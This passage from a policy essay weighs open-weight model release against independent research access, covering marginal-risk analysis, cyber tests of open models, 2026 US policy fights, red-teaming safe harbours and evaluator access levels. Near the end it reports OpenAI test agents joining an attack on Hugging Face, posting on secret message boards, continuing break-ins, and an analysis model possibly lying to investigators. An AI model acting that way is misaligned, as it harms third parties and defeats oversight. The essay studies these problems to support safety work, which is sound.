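- Some wanted more releases, while others put training and support first, so that people could use what already existed.
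- One group wrote that openness should be compulsory, and also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities.
- Some expected openness to redistribute power by itself, while others thought this depended on who builds, governs and uses the models.

Smith and colleagues argue that companies benefit from this disagreement because they can justify almost any degree of openness by appealing to one of these values. That seems right, and it suggests that advocates of participation would have more influence if they agreed on a few specific demands.

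The workshop is good evidence of what some informed people want, but weak evidence of what most people affected by AI want. More than half of registrants were academics, and most lived in the United States. One of the workshop's leaders also led the analysis of the notes. The participants did not settle how communities would exercise their power. A broadcaster can plausibly speak for the Māori speakers who gave it their recordings, but it is much harder to say who should vote on a model used worldwide. Smith and colleagues leave the choice of governance model to future research.

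Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that a vote is of little use to people who can't check what a company tells them. A community representative on a committee would be in a stronger position if she could ask an independent researcher to test the model. Open weights help researchers do such tests, but someone still has to give the community a seat on the committee.

Communities with real power might also want to use it in ways that conflict with open release. One of the workshop's proposals was to make it possible to withdraw a model. A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching it off, but if a community votes to withdraw an open model, nobody can recall the weights that people have already downloaded.

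## Do the risks of releasing model weights outweigh the gain in participation?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a mistaken release is permanent, even if it helps research. The argument over open weights is therefore largely about how dangerous the models are and how much of that danger would exist without them.

### The case against release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes five properties that set open models apart. More people can get an open model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, which is why researchers want one. But the developer can't take it back or see what people do with it.

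A developer can ask websites to remove a model's weights, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. Limits on who may download a model are also hard to enforce. Meta tried to restrict access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights became public anyway.

Monitoring depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts open models knows which ones its customers use, so it could help a developer look for misuse. Nobody is watching when someone runs the model on a private machine, and a person planning a crime has good reason to run it there.

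People can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that only one skilled team needs to do this. If the team publishes its altered version, people with no technical skill can download it. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data. A company can fix such a fault in a closed model for all users at once, but users of an open model have to choose to install the new version.

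Some open models have few safeguards to remove. When the non-profit SaferAI gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive computer security and potentially harmful biology, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the security test.

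Closed models aren't reliably safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, which can remove safeguards much as fine-tuning an open model can. Releasing a model's weights adds less risk than the total harm someone could do with the model, because some of that harm was already possible while it was closed.

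### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing model weights adds, and propose six steps for estimating it. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, which means using a model to search software for security flaws. Their assessments describe the situation in early 2024.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the attackers, their methods and their resources. Here they range from lone hackers to governments, all looking for flaws to exploit.
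2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** Attackers already had free tools that searched for flaws automatically.
3. **List the existing defences.** Software makers could run the same tools first and fix what they found. Many also paid outsiders to report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search successfully with an open model. Companies could monitor closed models more easily, but would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
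5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They could use language models too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of real people without their consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open image models made them much easier to produce, and people had already used the models to harm victims. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, so restricting the models' spread was no longer practical. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more realistic to act against model versions built to make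 such images and against the sites that distributed them.

They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they could not show on their own that open models had added to it. For example, a study that found a model giving accurate information about dangerous viruses also needed to check whether the same information was online.

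Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A low marginal risk therefore removes an objection to release without showing that release is worthwhile.

### Does the evidence still favour release in 2026?

The assumptions in the sixth step look much weaker now. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in computer security that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured. Open models have also been catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that their lag in this field has fallen to four to seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025.

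In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the other, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The table gives results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

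| Model | Average steps completed in the network attack | Times the model gained full control through a browser flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 of 32 | Not given here |
| Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 | 0 of 41 |
| Strongest US closed models | 28.5 of 32 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models, but it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it access to the network and directed it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attacks on well-defended companies would be harder.

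Kimi K3 added a lot of risk compared with the tools of early 2024, but less compared with GLM-5.2, which people could already download. Someone who compares each new model only with the last open one could approve every release in a series, even as the total risk grew considerably. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns about this and recommends that developers review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

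Comparisons with closed models can mislead too. AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on closed models to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, and a company can ban a customer it catches misusing its model. An attacker may therefore find a weaker open model more useful than a stronger closed one.

There is less public evidence on biology. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested them on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that someone might need to misuse biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other leading open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded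 that the release could add new biological capabilities, but went ahead. The result is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure the danger, because a written test can't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models gives defenders who can use the best closed models a few months to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A gap of four to seven months would have put an open model at the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, although AISI cautioned that open models might not match such a large advance on schedule. A discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the risks could become significant once open models reached that level. Moonshot released the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, so the July results may understate the abilities of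 the models people can now download.

The 2024 conclusion about vulnerability detection therefore no longer justifies releasing the most capable models without testing them first. It probably still holds for much less capable models, because people can already download stronger ones.

Most of the gain in participation comes from those weaker models, since researchers mostly study small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, and would need at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load. This hardware requirement prevents many attackers, as well as most independent researchers, from running the model privately.

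Delaying the release of the few largest models would therefore reduce participation less than a general restriction would. It would still reduce it somewhat, because findings from small models don't always apply to large ones, and researchers can rent time on a large model hosted by someone else. Small image models have also caused harm, so size is an imperfect guide to danger.

### A research agenda for safer open models

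Some supporters of openness want to reduce the risks by building better safety tools. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 people in San Francisco for this purpose, at the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. They came from universities, civil society, government and companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Twelve of them had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper.

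François and colleagues, who wrote up the results, argue that safety depends on the whole system around a model at least as much as on the model itself. Companies usually supply closed models with filters for harmful requests and answers. Someone who builds a product on an open model has to find and install such filters, and the available tools often duplicate each other or don't work together. The convening's research agenda has five priorities:

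- ways for the communities that AI affects to help decide what counts as safe;
- content filters that can keep up with new models and uses;
- safety tools that the whole open ecosystem can use;
- stronger safeguards for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf;
- broader lists of possible harms.

Independent researchers could contribute to all five. For example, a speaker of a language that the big companies neglect could help build a safety test for it. François and colleagues found that such tests are scarce. The agenda also informed the French government's AI summit in February 2025, so this group had at least some way to influence policy.

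The tools would mostly help honest developers avoid accidents, because someone who wants to misuse an open model can leave out the filter. François and colleagues answer by comparing this to computer security, where experts generally think that open tools help defenders more than attackers. That record is encouraging, but it comes from a field in which defenders can often fix a flaw quickly. The participants also met before the security advances of 2026. Mozilla, which paid for the meeting with Columbia, has long campaigned for open AI.

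### The open-weight paradox

Restrictions could also make things worse. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that they may move risky activity out of sight instead of reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the shortage of computing power in most countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Other countries can't train leading models, so they have to adapt open ones or send their data to foreign companies.

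Gomes expects that if governments restricted open models without offering an alternative, people would use AI through unofficial channels, countries would depend more on foreign clouds, and some users would move to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what was happening.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not how much misuse a limit on model weights would prevent or how many people would evade it. A restriction that many people evade may still reduce harm if most of those people are not dangerous.

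Gomes would leave the weights open and put controls in the chips. For example, a chip could produce a verifiable record of the training it ran and limit large jobs that lacked such a record. Liability laws, pre-release tests and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would support these controls.

Gomes concedes that existing chips lack the controls and will stay in use for years, that nobody has verified chips on the scale this would need, and that the records could threaten civil liberties. Gomes also concedes that hardware controls don't make anyone accountable by themselves, that liability law does little about misuse outside business, and that some people would evade any system that restricted access, even one that offered them a legal alternative.

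The civil liberties problem particularly affects independent researchers. A team that studies how safeguards fail has to retrain models in ways that resemble an attack. If chips recorded this work, the team might have to explain itself to a government or a chipmaker, and would lose much of the privacy that open weights provide. Exempting small jobs would protect most academic work, but it could exempt the removal of safeguards too, because that needs little computing power.

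### The American dispute of summer 2026

In the United States, the argument over open weights became entangled with competition from China. During 2025 officials had considered several ways to limit Chinese open models, which Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists:

- putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a licence;
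- publishing a security warning to discourage companies from using the models;
- letting American companies host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using powers over domestic supply chains against them.

Officials who opposed new regulation stopped all four, but some of them had left by the summer of 2026. On 19 June, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) warned that new rules might restrict open models, deliberately or by accident. It argued that this would harm education and competition, and push other countries towards Chinese models.

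Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model was cheap and close to the best American models on many tests, and talk of restrictions quickly returned. On 19 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. In the following days officials defended open models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China was reportedly considering its own limits on exports of open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

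On Friday 24 July, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter in support of open weights, according to Fortune (2026). The letter had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported. Meta and Palantir also signed that day. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, though both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The list closed with more than 270 names, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Open Athena, but not Anthropic.

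Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more computing power, data and testing tools. Granting these requests would help independent researchers produce evidence, but the signatories don't ask for researchers to have a say in the rules. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. For example, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers.

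Anthropic published its own position on 27 July, and stated that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little against misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic proposed three other measures:

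- keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- crack down on distillation on an industrial scale;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

Anthropic agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. It disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. Its main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. The comparison with computer security that François and colleagues rely on would not hold in such a case.

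Anthropic has an interest in the outcome too, since it sells closed models and accuses competitors of copying them. Mandatory tests could stop some open releases without a formal ban. If testers judged every model by what it could do after someone removed its safeguards, a developer might be allowed to sell access to a very capable model but not to publish its weights. That could be the right result, but supporters of open weights have reason to ask who would set the pass mark.

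On 4 August the White House showed companies a plan for testing advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that American open-weight models were exempt. The voluntary plan asked developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced security abilities. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House had no plans to publish the document (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), so outside researchers could not check or comment on the criteria.

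Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the administration changed course after an outcry from Silicon Valley and focused on making American models more competitive. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that by mid-October the administration had not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

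The exemption is odd if the main concern is that a release can't be undone. If the government finds a danger in a closed model after release, it can still act, but with an open model it can only warn people. A better justification is that American open models were less capable than closed ones, though that justification will weaken if the open models catch up. The dispute also showed how little influence independent researchers had. EleutherAI signed the letter, but companies led the campaign and saw the plan first.

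### Options between open and closed

Developers and governments have options besides publishing a model's weights or keeping them private. The table compares the main options by what independent researchers could still do under each.

| Option | How it reduces risk | What independent researchers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Gives testers and defenders time before the weights come out | Everything, but later | The developer usually chooses the early testers |
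| Download for approved users only | Keeps the weights from most people | Full access, if approved | Weights can leak, and outsiders may fail to qualify |
| Filtered training data | The model learns less about dangerous subjects | Full weights at once | Users can supply the missing information |
| Withheld modules | The developer removes separate dangerous abilities before release | Most of the model | Researchers have shown it only on a small scale |
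| Capability threshold | Stops or delays only the most dangerous releases | All models below the threshold | People may disagree about where to set it |
| Mandatory testing | Finds dangers before release | Models that pass, and perhaps the test results | Works poorly if other countries don't take part |

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3 had a similar effect. It offered the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so AISI and CAISI could report their results before that date.

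Eleven days is enough for a quick test but not for companies to repair their software. A longer delay would protect people better, but it would put open models further behind closed ones and make it harder for independent researchers to warn the public in time. A developer could also keep extending the delay, so it should announce a release date and the findings that would change it.

Filtering the training data restricts researchers much less. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls it one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. Researchers can still examine the activations and retrain the model, though they can't study the abilities the developer left out. They also need to know what the filter removed, or they may mistake a missing ability for a safe habit.

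Filtering training data has limits, since a user can give a filtered model dangerous documents to work from, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Computer security is probably harder to filter than biology, because writing good programs takes much of the same knowledge as finding flaws in them. Attempts to add lasting safeguards after training have been less successful, because further training can often undo them.

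The framework also recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer first estimates what a well-resourced group could get the model to do after altering it. The developer then considers who might misuse the model, where people will run it, and how well society could cope. The developer publishes the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable, restricts or stages the release if the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and suspends the release if the risk is unacceptable.

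Such a threshold can change over time. A model that was too dangerous to release in March may be acceptable in December if hospitals and companies have strengthened their defences. The framework relies on overall judgement rather than a formula for combining the factors, so a cautious developer and an eager one could place the same model in different categories. Z.AI helped write the framework and would apply it to its own models. An outside body would be a more credible judge, especially if it published its reasons and let independent researchers challenge them.

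For models well below the closed frontier, full release still seems best in most cases. It adds little risk, and independent researchers do most of their work on such models. For the few models near the frontier, filtering the data and delaying release of the weights for a fixed period would preserve more participation than keeping the weights closed. But researchers would need access during the delay, when their results could still affect the decision to release. Someone other than the developer should choose at least some of these researchers.

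## Can protected access to closed models include independent researchers instead?

A company can let outsiders study a closed model without publishing its weights. It can promise not to punish people who test its public product, or it can give a few invited researchers more access than its customers have. A promise could protect thousands of people, but they would still see only the model's outputs. Invited researchers may see internal models and training records, but the company usually chooses them and can remove material from their reports.

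### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech means asking it for some, which most companies' terms of service forbid. A company that notices can close the account or, in principle, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost researchers hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is hard if the company has also blocked their credit card and email address.

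The threat also affects which subjects people study and how they share their findings. Researchers described choosing milder topics than they would have liked, or sharing results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone who gave up the work, so it may understate the problem.

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments, and set out what researchers would owe in return:

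- a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith research, treats it as authorised under computer crime law, and waives any terms of use that forbid it;
- a technical safe harbour, in which the company makes all reasonable efforts not to suspend good-faith researchers, hears appeals openly, and restores accounts that it suspended wrongly;
- duties for researchers, who must test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users or looking at their data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

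The most important condition concerns who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for security research but kept "final and sole discretion" over that question, so either company could have withdrawn its protection from a study it disliked. Under the proposal, the judgement would depend on what the researcher did, and she could defend her conduct in court. A journalist who followed the rules would have the same protection as a professor.

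A company can only give up its own right to sue. It can't protect anyone from criminal charges, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance or pass laws for such cases.

The technical commitment is harder to carry out, because a company has to distinguish a researcher from a criminal who sends the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested two approaches. In the first, a trusted university, public body or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. For AI, the American computing programme NAIRR could help choose the institutions, which might include EleutherAI and Ai2.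 In the second, a company could keep control of account access but offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer.

Approving researchers in advance prevents interruptions, but companies could pick a handful of partners and leave out their critics. An institution that is responsible for misuse may also turn down the riskiest projects, which are sometimes the most useful. Appeals are open to people without an institution, but they happen after a suspension, which could already have ruined a study that depends on daily tests. A company could offer both advance approval and appeals.

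### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged outside testing.

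In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that any organisation can adopt. Its 2022 version for ordinary software is widely used. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the new text builds on efforts such as the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research. A standard text saves each company from writing its own, but it protects researchers only when they study the systems of companies that have adopted it.

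It may also leave disputes unresolved. When people disagree about good faith under the older version, HackerOne advises them to look to common practice in security research, but AI safety research has fewer settled customs. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had very different ideas about when to warn a company and whether to publish the prompts that broke its safeguards.

American state laws don't fill the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None contained a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model. Connecticut came closest by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so a permitted test doesn't count as one. But the model's developer can still treat the test as misuse and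 block it.

That review covered people who use AI to test other systems. People who test the AI itself probably get no more help, since the bills regulate large developers and give researchers neither duties nor protection. The bills could also make research slightly harder, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Disclose.io presents this as its own inference and notes that companies already refused such requests.

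California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and on public bodies to check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Outsiders benefit from the extra documents, but the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Some of the state bills and some proposed federal legislation include audit requirements, according to Goyal and colleagues. These requirements create work for auditors hired by the companies but don't protect researchers who work without an invitation.

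### Researchers whom companies invite

The table compares a safe harbour with the three main ways in which companies invite outsiders in.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Anyone who follows the rules | The public product | Their findings, usually after up to 90 days for repairs |
| Researcher access programme | Applicants the company accepts | Released models, sometimes with free credits or deeper access | Depends on the programme |
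| Contracted test or audit | An organisation the company picks | Unreleased models, sometimes with internal documents | A report, after the company checks it for secrets |
| Embedded evaluators | An organisation the company picks, with staff it approves | Internal models, training records and employees | A report, minus redactions and sometimes whole subjects |

Access programmes are the easiest of the three to enter, but applicants can't always tell how companies choose. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Some applicants never heard back. This may be due to overworked staff as easily as favouritism, but researchers can't plan a study if their applications go unanswered.

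Contracted tests usually take place shortly before a model's release. OpenAI divides its outside testing into evaluations of dangerous abilities, reviews of its methods, and trials by subject experts. Testers often have little time. Two leading evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

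Companies also read the results first. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, called it very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this was the purpose of the review. METR is well known and could complain publicly if a company went further, but a smaller group that needed the company's goodwill might keep quiet.

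Companies have been giving evaluators more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including those models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before acting. Companies normally hide this reasoning from customers, who also had no access to the internal models.

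### How much access is enough?

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code says this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't explain what any of these involves. In January 2026 they proposed three corresponding levels of access.

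| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, sometimes with chains of thought | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | All internals, with fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

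Evaluators also need time to design their own tests and repeat the ones that go wrong. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators currently get anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Longer access periods take up employees' time and can delay a launch.

Deeper access also creates security risks. Someone who can see token probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. A company can also let evaluators run tests on a model's internals through an interface, without handing over the weights.

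These levels would make it harder for a company to call a few days of ordinary chat "deep access". But they cover only tests for dangerous capabilities. They also describe what evaluators see without specifying who the evaluators are, so a company could give AL3 access to a friendly consultant and nobody else.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, focuses more on who does the work. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more private information and examine the whole company, including its security and decision-making. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier model developers and AAL-2 soon for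 the leading ones.

Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors would choose their own criteria. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would supervise them and could withdraw their accreditation. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that would get more work under this plan. Still, the rules would also restrict those groups, and they address the weakness in the EU levels.

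### Three investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later. According to The Decoder, METR soon called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents like this, or at least to review the investigations.

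No law obliged OpenAI to give outsiders access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach didn't trigger the reporting rules in SB 53, because the law covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI nevertheless had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings, and worked with the non-profits METR and Redwood Research on a separate study of the agents' behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

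METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for testing or for wider use?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
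4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

In an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, METR had proposed questions much like the first six. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seven questions left out three other subjects from METR's post: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and repairs. A regulator would probably want answers on most of these subjects.

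OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into its systems after 13 July.

Within those limits, they saw far more than outsiders without access could have. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a secret message board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They originally had two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. The extra time let them correct a misreading. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

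The investigators could not prompt the main model, a research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but not test why. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, their access to the model would not reach AL1, yet they had far more internal records than most evaluators get, so a single level doesn't describe their case very well.

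The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run the same model. The investigators found that Sol sometimes described malicious behaviour too favourably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, but METR took no fee.

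OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They could also describe the general terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They reported that it had not, except where noted in the text.

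METR also acknowledged that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A researcher who expects to need the same company's permission again has a reason to soften her criticism, even if she takes no money and nobody asks her to change anything.

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during six days in July, but weak evidence of whether OpenAI's safety measures work. It is still useful, because without it the public would have had to rely much more on the company's own report, which the investigators didn't see before publication.

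### Evaluators inside the companies

The breach strengthened the case for giving outsiders access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught it, because the problem arose during development. It also points out that some risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning a model. Apollo wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's, and it offers this kind of evaluation itself.

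By September 2026 the leading companies had promised something similar. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, not just before release. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that this plan named no partner, set no terms for access, and mentioned office visits only as a possibility for the most sensitive work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also published four areas for assessors to study and seven principles for them to follow, including giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication.

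OpenAI published the details on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations and set out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing "cool off" periods. These protocols resemble some of the rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
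| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |

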